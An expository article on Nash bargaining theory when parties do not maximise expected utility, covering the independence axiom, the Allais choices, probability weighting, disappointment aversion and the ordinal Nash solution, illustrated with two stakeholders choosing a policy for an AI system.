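# Bargaining over lotteries when the parties do not maximise expected utility

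## What does bargaining theory assume about lotteries, and how do people depart from it?

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement that each is free to refuse. Its standard form comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) what two people should expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way and neither can affect the other without consent. His examples were wage negotiations, trade between two states, and a single seller facing a single buyer. He idealised the parties by assuming that both are highly rational and bargain equally well, and that each fully knows the other's tastes.

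In bargaining theory, the parties can agree on lotteries as well as on definite outcomes. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that add up to one. Nash assumed that each party values a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Since the early 1950s, economists and psychologists have documented choices that do not fit this assumption, and several rival models now describe them.

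Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that economists use Nash's theory in two ways. Nash offered it as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do, while other writers treat the same mathematics as a recommendation that an impartial arbitrator could make. The assumption about lotteries matters for both uses, since an arbitrator who proposes a coin flip also needs to know what it is worth to the people bound by it.

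### A choice between two policies

Suppose two stakeholders must agree on one policy for an AI system's behaviour. Policy X gives the first stakeholder a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0.2. Policy Y gives the first 0.2 and the second 1. If they don't agree, they get the disagreement outcome, D, which is worth 0 to both. On a graph with one stakeholder's utility on each axis, these outcomes are the points (1, 0.2), (0.2, 1) and (0, 0). The feasible set is all the utility pairs the parties can reach by agreement. Without lotteries, it contains only these three points, so the parties cannot compromise between X and Y.

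Now suppose the stakeholders toss a fair coin to choose between X and Y. How much each values the toss depends on their utilities, which describe preferences over lotteries in the theory that Nash took over from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The first stakeholder's best outcome is X, with utility 1, and the worst is D, with utility 0. A utility of 0.2 for Y means that this stakeholder is indifferent between getting Y for sure and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of X and an 80 per cent chance of D.

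The coin toss gives a half chance of X and a half chance of Y. If we replace Y with the lottery that the first stakeholder finds equally good, a 0.2 chance of X and a 0.8 chance of D, the total chance of X becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 goes to D. The toss therefore has utility 0.6 for the first stakeholder and, by the same reasoning, 0.6 for the second. This puts it at (0.6, 0.6), halfway along the straight line between X and Y.

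Everything in that calculation depends on the replacement. It presumes that two things which a party likes equally well on their own remain interchangeable when they sit inside a larger lottery. Nash wrote this down as the fifth of his assumptions about individual preference. The other four are that a person can compare any two lotteries, that the comparisons are transitive, that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either, and that preferences are continuous in the probabilities. Together they yield a utility function u with the property that

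u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B),

where pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The function is unique once one fixes its zero and its unit.

When this equation applies to both parties, the utility pair of a mixture is the same weighted average of the utility pairs of its parts, so it lies on the straight line between them. The parties can reach every point on that line by varying p. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is convex, so allowing lotteries makes the feasible set convex. In the example, lotteries turn three isolated points into a filled triangle.

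Kıbrıs states the two conditions behind convexity separately: the parties must be able to agree on lotteries, and their preferences over lotteries must obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The second is easy to forget because the first is easy to check, requiring only a random device such as a coin and parties who will abide by the result. de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, adds that the straight line also depends on the choice of utility scale. A von Neumann–Morgenstern preference is only an ordering of lotteries. Squaring all of a party's positive utilities would still represent the same ordering, but the mixtures would no longer lie on straight lines. Nash's picture requires a scale on which utility is linear in probability. At least one such scale exists for a party who obeys the axioms, but none exists for a party who breaks the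 fifth assumption.

### Three ways to pick an agreement

Nash required the agreement to meet four conditions. No other feasible point may give both parties more utility. If the feasible set is symmetric between the parties, they must get equal utility. If the parties would agree on some point, they must still agree on it when other options are removed, which Kıbrıs calls contraction independence. Finally, multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant must not change the underlying agreement, because the party's preferences are the same. Nash built this last condition into his set-up rather than listing it as an axiom.

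Only the Nash solution meets all four. It is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' utility gains over disagreement, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of D. In the example, each policy alone gives a product of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The coin flip gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and no other mixture gives a higher product.

The proof relies heavily on convexity. The first step is to rescale the utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). If some feasible point had utilities adding up to more than 2, convexity would make the whole line segment from (1, 1) to that point feasible. Close to (1, 1), the product along this segment would exceed 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and it fits inside a large symmetric region with this line as its upper edge. In that region,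 (1, 1) is the only point that satisfies symmetry and efficiency, and by contraction independence it is also the solution for the original set. Nash also needs convexity to guarantee a single maximum. With X and Y but no lotteries, the two policies tie at 0.2 and the product rule does not choose between them.

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. The options that disappear may include the best deal one party could have hoped for, and that party's bargaining position arguably suffers. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different list of four axioms, which again singles out one solution. In place of contraction independence they put a monotonicity condition: if new options appear and the other party's best hope stays where it was, a party must not end up worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the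 efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of the best gain it could hope for, so that

(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂),

where aᵢ is party i's highest utility among the agreements that leave nobody worse off than D. Both stakeholders in the example could hope for 1, so the solution is again (0.6, 0.6).

In an example from Kıbrıs, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give different tariffs. The European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the country's is √t, and both get 0 if talks fail. The Nash solution sets t = 1/3, with utilities of about 0.67 for the Union and 0.58 for the country. The most either side could get is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal utilities, which requires a tariff of about 0.38 and gives each about 0.62.

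The egalitarian solution, due to Ehud Kalai, gives both parties the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. It too selects (0.6, 0.6) for the two policies, but its choice depends on the units of utility. If the second stakeholder's utilities are doubled, so that X becomes (1, 0.4) and Y becomes (0.2, 2), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still select a fair coin. The egalitarian solution instead puts a probability of 0.75 on X, which equalises the parties' gains at 0.8. Anyone who uses it has to assume that one unit of utility means the same thing for both people, which von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences cannot establish.

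All three rules depend only on the utility pairs. De Clippel illustrates the problem with five situations that are identical in utility terms. In one, two risk-neutral people share money on equal terms. In another, a risk-lover bargains with a risk-averse partner, and in a third, two people divide four apples and four bananas. Nash's theory has to give the same utilities in all five, although only the first is plainly symmetric in economic terms. De Clippel recovers the Nash solution from explicit outcomes and preferences by adding a milder requirement, that tastes for unavailable outcomes should not matter, but still assumes that the parties obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

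### The independence axiom and the Allais choices

The replacement step is more familiar as the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who prefers A to B also prefers a mixture of A and a third lottery C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Nash states the version for equally good A and B. The intuition is that C should not influence the choice, because when C comes up it makes no difference whether the person had chosen A or B.

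In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which many people violate it. Sarver (2024), in *Responses to Puzzles*, works through a version with these four lotteries:

- A: 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, nothing with probability 0.01
- B: 2,400 for sure
- C: 2,500 with probability 0.33, nothing with probability 0.67
- D: 2,400 with probability 0.34, nothing with probability 0.66

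(The letters here label lotteries over money, and D is not the disagreement outcome.) People typically choose B over A and C over D. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing B over A under expected utility means that u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400). Subtracting 0.66·u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500), which is the condition for choosing D over C, so no utility function allows both B and C. The only difference between the pairs is that the second replaces a 0.66 chance of 2,400 with a 0.66 chance of nothing in both lotteries. Under the independence axiom, this shared part should not affect the choice, but it does for many people because in the first pair it makes 2,400 certain in B.

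In a related pattern, many people prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but when both probabilities are divided by four, the same people prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. This gives each original option a three-quarters chance of being replaced by nothing. A risk that talks will collapse changes proposals in the same way, so people who reverse their preference here may rank two proposals differently once breakdown becomes likely.

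Starmer (2000) surveys the experiments that led theorists to seek alternatives to expected utility theory, and later experiments that tested those alternatives. These models matter for bargaining theory because each specifies how people value a mixture of lotteries.

### Models that give up independence

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people attach a decision weight to each probability. Applied outcome by outcome, their original formula can lead a person to choose a lottery that is never better and sometimes worse than the alternative. For example, if a person gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.15 and a 20 per cent chance a weight of 0.25, a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 100 and another 10 per cent chance of 99 scores 29.85, while a 20 per cent chance of 100 scores 25.

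Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, avoids this by transforming cumulative probabilities. Rank the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ. The value of the lottery is

V = Σᵢ [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)]·u(xᵢ),

with the first outcome receiving weight w(p₁). The weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. With two outcomes the formula shrinks to w(p)·u(better) + (1 − w(p))·u(worse). If w(p) = p, the model is expected utility. If w is convex, good outcomes get less weight than their probability, and such a weighting is pessimistic. Sarver's example amounts to w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which turns a half chance of the better outcome into a weight of about 0.29.

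Assuming that people are pessimistic at every probability is a convenient simplification. Tversky and Kahneman concluded in 1992 that the data fit better with a different pattern, in which people give too much weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes. Such a person may like a small chance of a large prize and still dislike a coin flip.

Expected utility keeps probabilities as they are and allows utility to bend. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, did the reverse, replacing independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. Imagine two lotteries whose payments rise and fall together, and average what they pay case by case. A preference between two lotteries must survive when one averages each of them in this way with the same third lottery. The resulting theory is rank-dependent utility with u(x) = x. For non-negative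 payments one can write the value, in the form that the Experimental Economics Center (2006) uses, as

V = ∫ w(G(t)) dt,

where G(t) is the probability that the lottery pays more than t. All aversion to risk in this theory comes from w.

In Faruk Gul's model, the source of the trouble is disappointment. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, added a single parameter, β, to expected utility. An outcome disappoints if it is worse than the lottery's own sure equivalent, and disappointing outcomes count extra. The value v of a lottery solves

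v = Σ p(x)·u(x) + β·Σ p(x)·(u(x) − v), with the second sum running only over outcomes where u(x) ≤ v.

The first sum is expected utility. When β is positive, the second is negative, and its magnitude grows with the size and likelihood of disappointment. When β is 0, the formula reduces to expected utility, and a β between −1 and 0 describes someone who relishes a pleasant surprise. Because v appears on both sides, one has to solve for it. With two outcomes, the better one, which has probability p, gets the weight p/(1 + β(1 − p)). If β = 1, a probability of one half gets a weight of one third.

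That weight is a convex function of p whenever β is positive. On lotteries with only two outcomes, a disappointment-averse person is therefore indistinguishable from a pessimist with a suitable w. The coin flip between policies X and Y has only two outcomes, so an arbitrator could not infer from any answer about it which model applies.

The models separate once there are three outcomes, over a property known as betweenness: if a person is indifferent between two lotteries, every mixture of them is just as good as either. This is the third assumption on Nash's 1950 list. Gul's model keeps it and drops only the fifth. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, restate a result by Eddie Dekel that covers the whole family. Any preference that satisfies betweenness, together with ordering, continuity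 and a taste for more money, has a value v that solves

v = Σ p(x)·k(x, v),

where k is a utility function that may change with the value of the lottery under evaluation. Under expected utility k does not depend on v. For Gul's preferences with positive β, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also found a formula that avoids the circularity: compute the lottery's sure equivalent under each of the utility functions k(·, v) in turn, and take the lowest.

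Rank-dependent utility with a curved w does not in general satisfy betweenness. Under Sarver's weighting with u(x) = x, a sure 50 and a 75 per cent chance of 100 are both worth 50. A fair coin flip between them gives 100 with probability 0.375, 50 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.125, which is worth about 43. Someone with these preferences likes the two options equally but would pay to avoid choosing between them by coin flip. A disappointment-averse person who likes two options equally also likes a coin flip between them just as much. With β = 1, for example, a sure 50, a two-thirds chance of 100 and a coin flip between the two are all equally good.

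### Curved utility and curved weighting

A person can dislike gambling and still maximise expected utility. If their utility for money is concave, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, they will turn down fair bets without breaking any of the axioms. For each of the four Allais lotteries, the table gives the sure amount that each of four people would consider equally good.

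| Person | A | B | C | D | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, u(x) = x | 2,409 | 2,400 | 825 | 816 | A and C |
| Expected utility, u(x) = √x | 2,385 | 2,400 | 272 | 277 | B and D |
| Yaari, w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | 2,178 | 2,400 | 454 | 450 | B and C |
| Gul, u(x) = x and β = 1 | 2,385 | 2,400 | 494 | 492 | B and C |

The second person is very risk-averse, and so takes the safe 2,400 and also the slightly safer lottery in the second pair. The last two people have linear utility for money but still make the Allais choices. We can detect a departure from expected utility only from the combination of choices, not from a single refusal to gamble.

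Smoothly concave utility has little effect on small bets and a large effect on big ones, whereas probability weighting can affect both equally. Someone with linear utility who gives a half chance of winning a weight of 0.4 accepts an even-chance bet only if the possible gain is at least one and a half times the possible loss, whatever the stakes. In Sarver's illustration, this person refuses to risk 100 to win 125 or 10,000 to win 14,000, but accepts risking 10,000 to win 16,000. Weighting therefore seems to explain better why people refuse small favourable bets. However, Sarver reports an objection by Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal that weighting also has difficulty producing those refusals once the other risks people already face are taken into account.

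One person can have both forms of curvature. Sarver reports a result by Chew Soo Hong, Edi Karni and Safra that a rank-dependent preference is averse to every increase in risk exactly when u is concave and w is convex. But the two forms have different effects in bargaining. If two people with utility √x split one unit of money equally, each gets a utility of about 0.71, while a coin toss for the whole amount gives each 0.5. They prefer the split, but the toss still lies on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), as in Nash's argument, and their feasible set is convex. If they weight a half chance at less than a half, the toss falls below that line.

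## When do lotteries stop filling the gaps between agreements?

Suppose that both stakeholders choosing between policies X and Y are pessimists with the weighting function w(p) = p². They value definite outcomes as before, so X still gives (1, 0.2), Y gives (0.2, 1) and D gives (0, 0). A half chance of the better outcome now has a weight of only a quarter. Chew, Epstein and Segal show in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (1991) that a person with these weights values a lottery as if someone drew from it twice and paid out the worse result.

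Take the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. X is the better outcome for the first stakeholder, who gives it the weight p². The second stakeholder prefers Y, which has probability 1 − p, and gives it the weight (1 − p)². Their utilities are therefore

u₁ = 0.2 + 0.8p² and u₂ = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p)².

A fair coin gives each of them a utility of 0.4, compared with 0.6 under expected utility. As p rises from 0 to 1, the lotteries trace a curve from Y to X that bends towards D. Under expected utility they traced a straight line, along which the two utilities always added up to 1.2. The sum is now 0.4 + 0.8[w(p) + w(1 − p)], which is less than 1.2 whenever the two weights add up to less than one.

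Lotteries between X and D lie on the straight line joining them. Both parties prefer X to D, so both give X the weight w(p), which puts the lottery at (w(p), 0.2w(p)). When the parties share the same w, a lottery falls below the line only if they disagree about which outcome is better. Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, consider only lotteries between an agreement and disagreement, but they let each party have its own w, so the line from D to X can bend too.

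The Nash product u₁u₂ is 0.16 + 0.64(p − ½)⁴. It is highest, at 0.2, when p is 0 or 1, and lowest, at 0.16, when p is ½. The fair coin flip, which was the best agreement under expected utility, is now the worst of all mixtures of X and Y. The product rule ties the two policies, as it would if the parties had no coin. *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* (Köbberling and Peters, 2003) leaves the Nash solution out of its axiomatic treatment of rank-dependent bargainers, partly because their feasible sets need not be convex, so the solution may not be well defined.

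The flip is still useful, though. Each stakeholder prefers it to the other's policy (0.4 against 0.2), and no other lottery over X, Y and D is better for both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still selects it because it gives both the same fraction of their best possible payoff.

### How much pessimism rules out the coin flip?

For any weighting function that both parties share, the flip gives each of them 0.2 + 0.8w(½). Its Nash product exceeds that of X or Y if

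(0.2 + 0.8w(½))² > 0.2, or w(½) > (√5 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.309.

In Gul's model, a half chance of the better outcome has weight 1/(2 + β), so the condition becomes β < √5 − 1 ≈ 1.24. With these weights, the same threshold applies when biased coins are allowed. Below it, the fair coin has the highest product of any mixture of X and Y. Above it, every mixture has a lower product than the two policies. At the threshold, the policies and all their mixtures have a product of 0.2.

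The more tolerable each stakeholder finds the other's policy, the less pessimism it takes to rule out the coin toss. If that policy is worth s instead of 0.2, the coin toss has the higher Nash product only if w(½) > √s/(1 + √s). When s is close to 0, losing is almost as bad as having no agreement, so even a very pessimistic pair does better on the Nash product with a coin toss. When s is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.41.

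### Adding a sure compromise

If we add a third policy, Z, that gives each stakeholder 0.5 for certain, neither would want it under expected utility, because the coin flip gives each 0.6. With w(p) = p², the flip gives each 0.4, so both prefer Z. The product rule then selects Z, whose product is 0.25.

The flip beats Z for both parties only if 0.2 + 0.8w(½) > 0.5, which requires w(½) > 0.375, or β < 2/3 in Gul's model. The table compares five attitudes to risk, and each row assumes that both parties share the same one. The second row uses the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 to choices about gains.

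| Attitude to lotteries | Weight of a half chance | Flip's utility for each | Flip's Nash product | Product above X and Y? | Both prefer flip to Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 | Yes | Yes |
| Tversky and Kahneman's weights | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |
| Gul, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.22 | Yes | No |
| w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | No | No |
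| w(p) = p² | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 | No | No |

The weights in the second row are the only ones here that come from data, and the coin flip still ranks first under them. The running example with w(p) = p² therefore assumes a strong departure from expected utility. But if Z were slightly better, at 0.55 instead of 0.5, people with Tversky and Kahneman's weights would prefer it to the flip, while people who maximise expected utility would still prefer the flip.

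If only one stakeholder is a pessimist, the two no longer agree about Z. Suppose the first maximises expected utility and the second has w(p) = p². The flip is then worth 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second, so the first prefers the flip to Z, while the second prefers Z.

### What depends on the utility scale?

On the scale used so far, the feasible set is no longer convex. But we can stretch the scale without changing how either stakeholder ranks lotteries. Leave every utility up to 0.2 alone, and replace each higher utility u with

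0.2 + 0.8√((u − 0.2)/0.8).

On the new scale, the lottery with probability p of X is at (0.2 + 0.8p, 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p)). These points form the same straight line that expected utility gave, with the coin flip again at (0.6, 0.6). Policy Z moves to about (0.69, 0.69). The stakeholders' preferences have not changed, and both still prefer Z to the coin flip.

The stretch does change the Nash product. The flip's product was 0.16 on the old scale, below those of X and Y, and is 0.36 on the new one, above both. So the claim that the product rule rejects the flip in favour of X or Y is meaningful only relative to a fixed scale, whereas the ranking of the flip against Z is a fact about preferences that anyone could check by offering the choice. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions*, make the same distinction in general terms: the convexity of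 a value function depends on the scale, but whether a person ever prefers a mixture to the better of its two parts does not.

Like expected utility, rank-dependent utility has a natural scale, although it is not linear in probability. In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker (1994) proved that if a person's preferences fit the model, only one weighting function w represents them, and the utility function u is unique once we fix its zero and unit. The stretched scale above is therefore not a rank-dependent utility scale for the same stakeholders, even though it orders lotteries the same way.

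Wakker also showed how to find u without knowing w. Take someone with u(x) = x and w(p) = p², and suppose that we know neither function. We offer pairs of even-chance lotteries and adjust the amounts until the person is indifferent:

- 200 or 100 is as good as 350 or 50
- 200 or 50 is as good as 350 or 0

In both lines, raising the better prize from 200 to 350 makes up for a loss on the worse prize. The better prize is always the same one, so its weight is the same in all four lotteries and cancels out. The step from 100 to 50 therefore matters as much to this person as the step from 50 to 0, which makes 50 the midpoint in utility between 0 and 100. We can then offer a choice between 50 for sure and a coin flip between 100 and 0. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the two, while someone with a convex w prefers the sure 50, which is how a sagging frontier shows up in choices.

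Safra and Zilcha (1993), in *Bargaining solutions without the expected utility hypothesis*, found that some preferences outside expected utility determine a utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, and that axioms similar to Nash's then lead to a similar product. That gives the product a definite value, but an arbitrator still has to explain why the agreement should depend on this scale rather than another that ranks the lotteries in the same order.

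The comparison between pessimists and expected-utility maximisers also depends on what we hold fixed. If an arbitrator asks Nash's question, what chance of X (with D otherwise) is as good as Y, a pessimist with w(p) = p² and a utility of 0.2 for Y will answer about 45 per cent, because 0.45² is about 0.2, while an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility will answer 20 per cent.

Suppose instead that the pessimist gives the expected-utility maximiser's answers, 20 per cent for Y and 50 per cent for Z. The pessimist's utilities are then 0.04 for Y and 0.25 for Z, and the coin flip between X and Y is worth 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.28. If both stakeholders answer this way about their own less-favoured policy and Z, they both prefer the coin flip to Z. An arbitrator who measures utilities by Nash's question therefore can't conclude from pessimism alone that the parties will reject the coin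 flip.

Holding the utilities of definite policies fixed makes sense if those utilities have a meaning independent of risk. Wakker argues that they do, because economics needs a single notion of utility for both welfare judgements and risky choices. He acknowledges that the dominant view since the 1950s has been that a utility function measured from risky choices applies only to such choices.

### Who likes mixtures?

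A person has quasi-convex preferences if they never consider a mixture of two lotteries better than the better of the two, and quasi-concave preferences if they never consider it worse than the worse of the two. Betweenness means that both properties hold.

Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, describes how people choose alone among two lotteries and any mixture of them. People with strictly quasi-convex preferences always take one of the two lotteries. People with strictly quasi-concave preferences may choose a mixture, much as a consumer may want some of each good. They then need a way to commit to the result, since after the draw they may prefer the option that didn't come up.

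In rank-dependent utility, the attitude to mixing depends only on the shape of w. Mixing two lotteries averages their probabilities of giving more than each level of utility. If w is convex, the weight of an average probability is at most the average of the weights. A lottery's value adds up these weights over all levels of utility, so the mixture is worth no more than the average of its parts. If both stakeholders have a convex w, mixtures of any two agreements therefore lie on or below the straight line between them. If both have a concave w, mixtures lie on or above the line.

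Wakker later proved the converse, that if a person with rank-dependent preferences never prefers a mixture of two lotteries to the better of the two, w must be convex. His theorem assumes that w is strictly increasing, so that every increase in the chance of a better outcome affects the person's preferences. Wang and Wu dropped that assumption and found exactly one more family of preferences, in which a person judges a lottery by a weighted average of its worst outcome and one of its quantiles, such as the median.

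Lotteries can add very little to the feasible set when stakeholders judge them by their median outcome. Suppose both stakeholders do this and value a fair coin toss between X and Y at the worse of its two outcomes. Any coin biased towards X is then worth (1, 0.2), the same as X, and any coin biased towards Y is worth the same as Y. Lotteries between the two policies therefore add only the fair coin's point, (0.2, 0.2), where each stakeholder gets only the value of the policy they like less.

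Gul's model satisfies betweenness, yet with β = 1 both stakeholders prefer Z to the coin flip. This can happen because each of them prefers one of X and Y to the other. Betweenness implies that the flip's value lies between those of the better and worse policies, but not necessarily halfway. So an arbitrator cannot conclude that lotteries will fill the gap between X and Y just because the parties don't mind a coin flip between equally good options.

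Some people who like mixtures of equally good lotteries may still reject a coin flip in favour of a sure compromise. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' formula for Gul's preferences values a lottery at its lowest sure equivalent under several utility functions. They place this formula in a wider class called cautious expected utility. If two lotteries are equally good by such a rule, every utility function puts both at or above their common value, and so puts any mixture of them there too. The mixture is therefore at least as good as either lottery. But a sure amount is its own equivalent under every utility function, so the caution applies only to risky options and can favour a sure compromise over a coin flip.

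Rank-dependent utility cannot describe a person who is averse to every increase in risk and also strictly likes mixtures, because the first attitude requires a convex w, which rules out the second. Chew and colleagues developed a more flexible class, quadratic utility, in which the value of a lottery depends on products of pairs of probabilities. One example is the product of two expected utilities, such as the Nash product of two expected-utility maximisers. This product is higher for the coin flip than for X or Y, so anyone who ranked lotteries by it would strictly prefer the mixture to either of its parts. Quadratic utility also includes the case w(p) = p², in which a person dislikes mixtures.

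Early experiments do not support a general dislike of mixing. Crawford reports that Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and their mixture. About 45 per cent of the observations violated betweenness, and 59 per cent of these violations suggested a liking for mixtures and 41 per cent a dislike. In later experiments by Camerer, by Chew and Waller, and by Conlisk, the violations were split about equally. An older study by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had found people choosing at random, but its design could detect only a liking for mixtures. These results make it risky to assume a convex w for everyone, although they concern individual choices over lotteries, not agreements with another party.

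A dislike of mixing can also come from the timing of the draw. Crawford describes a result by Kreps and Porteus that people who must make another decision before they learn a lottery's outcome have quasi-convex preferences over lotteries when that decision is left out of the description, even if they maximise expected utility. Suppose that each stakeholder has to prepare for one policy before the coin lands, and loses 0.1 if the other policy comes up. Preparing for X gives the first stakeholder an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and preparing for Y gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The flip is worth 0.55 instead of 0.6, so the frontier bends inward although neither stakeholder distorts any probability. Tossing the coin before they prepare removes the loss.

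### Mixing outcomes instead of probabilities

Two people bargaining over something divisible can combine two agreements by averaging what the agreements pay in each case, instead of drawing one at random. Wang and Wu point to variance to show how different the two operations are. Averaging two random losses diversifies them and reduces variability, whereas throwing a die to decide which one applies increases it.

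Suppose two people with u(x) = x and w(p) = p² have one unit of money to share. Under one agreement, the first person gets everything if a coin lands heads and the second gets everything if it lands tails. Another agreement reverses this. Each agreement is worth 0.25 to each person. If they toss a second coin to choose between the agreements, each still has a half chance of getting everything, worth 0.25. But if they average the payments, each gets half a unit however the coin lands, which is worth 0.5.

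Wakker and Yang (2019), in *A powerful tool for analyzing concave/convex utility and weighting functions*, proved a general version for uncertain events. Under rank-dependent utility, averaging the payments of two options never produces an option worse than both if and only if utility is concave and the weighting function is convex. They extended their method to known probabilities in *Concave/convex weighting and utility functions for risk* (2021). A convex weighting function therefore helps make people like mixtures of outcomes, even though it makes them dislike mixtures of probabilities.

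Bargaining over money often needs no lotteries, because the utility pairs from sure divisions can already form a convex set. If two people with utility √x divide one unit, for example, their sure divisions satisfy u₁² + u₂² = 1, a curve that bulges away from the disagreement point D. Driesen, Lombardi and Peters (2016), in *Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining*, note that sure divisions of a divisible good give a convex set when utilities are concave, and they extend the result to some parties who are pessimistic about unknown probabilities. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, obtain a convex set for a divisible sum under Yaari's theory by averaging payments.

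Divisibility doesn't help if a small share is worth disproportionately little. Suppose both people get utility x² from a share x of a company, as might happen if the shares are valuable mainly to whoever controls it. An equal division then gives each of them 0.25. With w(p) = p², a coin toss for the whole company also gives each of them 0.25. The sure divisions and the lotteries for the whole company trace the same curve, which sags towards the origin, so neither fills the gap left by the other.

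Policies X and Y have no halfway point unless someone designs one, such as Z. The AI system could also alternate, following X on odd days and Y on even days. If each stakeholder's utility is the average over the days, both get 0.6 for certain, whatever their weighting functions.

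## What does the Nash solution mean without expected utility?

When parties do not maximise expected utility, the agreement with the highest Nash product depends on the utility scale, so an arbitrator has to justify the choice of scale. In *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992) avoid this problem by defining the solution in terms of preferences. They describe a bargaining problem by the possible agreements, the disagreement outcome D, and each party's ranking of lotteries over these outcomes.

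Write p·x for the lottery that gives agreement x with probability p and D otherwise. (Small letters stand for any agreement, capitals for the policies in the running example.) An agreement y is an ordinal Nash solution if two conditions hold for every agreement x and every p:

- if the first party prefers p·x to y, the second party finds p·y at least as good as x
- if the second party prefers p·x to y, the first party finds p·y at least as good as x

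Suppose agreement y has been proposed and the first party demands x instead. Pressing the demand creates a risk of 1 − p that the talks collapse. The demand is credible if the first party would rather run that risk for x than accept y. The second party has an answer if it would rather insist on y, at the same risk, than accept x. The agreement y stands if every credible demand, from either side, has an answer.

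If the two stakeholders maximise expected utility, the coin flip between X and Y is worth 0.6 to each. The first prefers p·X to the flip when p is above 0.6, and so would accept any risk of breakdown below 40 per cent to get X. The second gets only 0.2 from X and would insist on the flip as long as 0.6p is at least 0.2, which is a risk of up to 67 per cent. The second can therefore answer every credible demand for X, and the first can do the same for Y. De Clippel places this reasoning in a tradition going back to Frederik Zeuthen, who in 1930 explained concessions in bargaining by how much risk of conflict each side would bear.

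### Why expected utility leads back to the product

Suppose both parties maximise expected utility, the utility of D is 0 for each, and some agreement is better than D for both. Then the agreements that stand are exactly those with the highest Nash product.

Suppose first that y has the highest product and that the first party credibly demands x. Then

p·u₁(x) > u₁(y).

Multiplying both sides by u₂(y) gives p·u₁(x)·u₂(y) > u₁(y)·u₂(y). The right-hand side is at least u₁(x)·u₂(x), because no product is higher than that of y. Dividing by u₁(x) leaves

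p·u₂(y) > u₂(x),

so the second party would rather insist on y than give in. The same steps with the parties exchanged deal with demands from the second party.

Now suppose that some x has a higher product than y. At least one party must prefer x to y; say it is the first. The higher product means that

u₁(y)/u₁(x) < u₂(x)/u₂(y).

The left-hand ratio is below 1, so we can choose a p below 1 that lies between the two ratios. At this p the first party's demand is credible, since p·u₁(x) > u₁(y). The second party has no answer, since p·u₂(y) < u₂(x). So y does not stand. (If u₂(y) is 0, the second party has nothing to defend, and the conclusion is immediate.)

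Neither half of the proof uses convexity, so the result also holds when the stakeholders cannot randomise. X and Y then have the same Nash product, and both are solutions.

### Pessimists and the two policies

Under rank-dependent utility, p·x is worth w(p)·u(x). For two stakeholders with w(p) = p², the coin flip is worth 0.4 to each, and the sure compromise Z is worth 0.5. The table shows the highest risk of breakdown the challenger would run to get the alternative, and the highest the other stakeholder would run to keep the current agreement.

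| On the table | Demand | Challenger's highest risk | Defender's highest risk | Does the demand succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | X, by the first | 37% | 29% | Yes |
| Coin flip | Z, by either | 11% | None | Yes |
| Z | X, by the first | 29% | 37% | No |
| X | Y, by the second | 55% | 55% | No |
| X | Coin flip, by the second | 29% | 37% | No |
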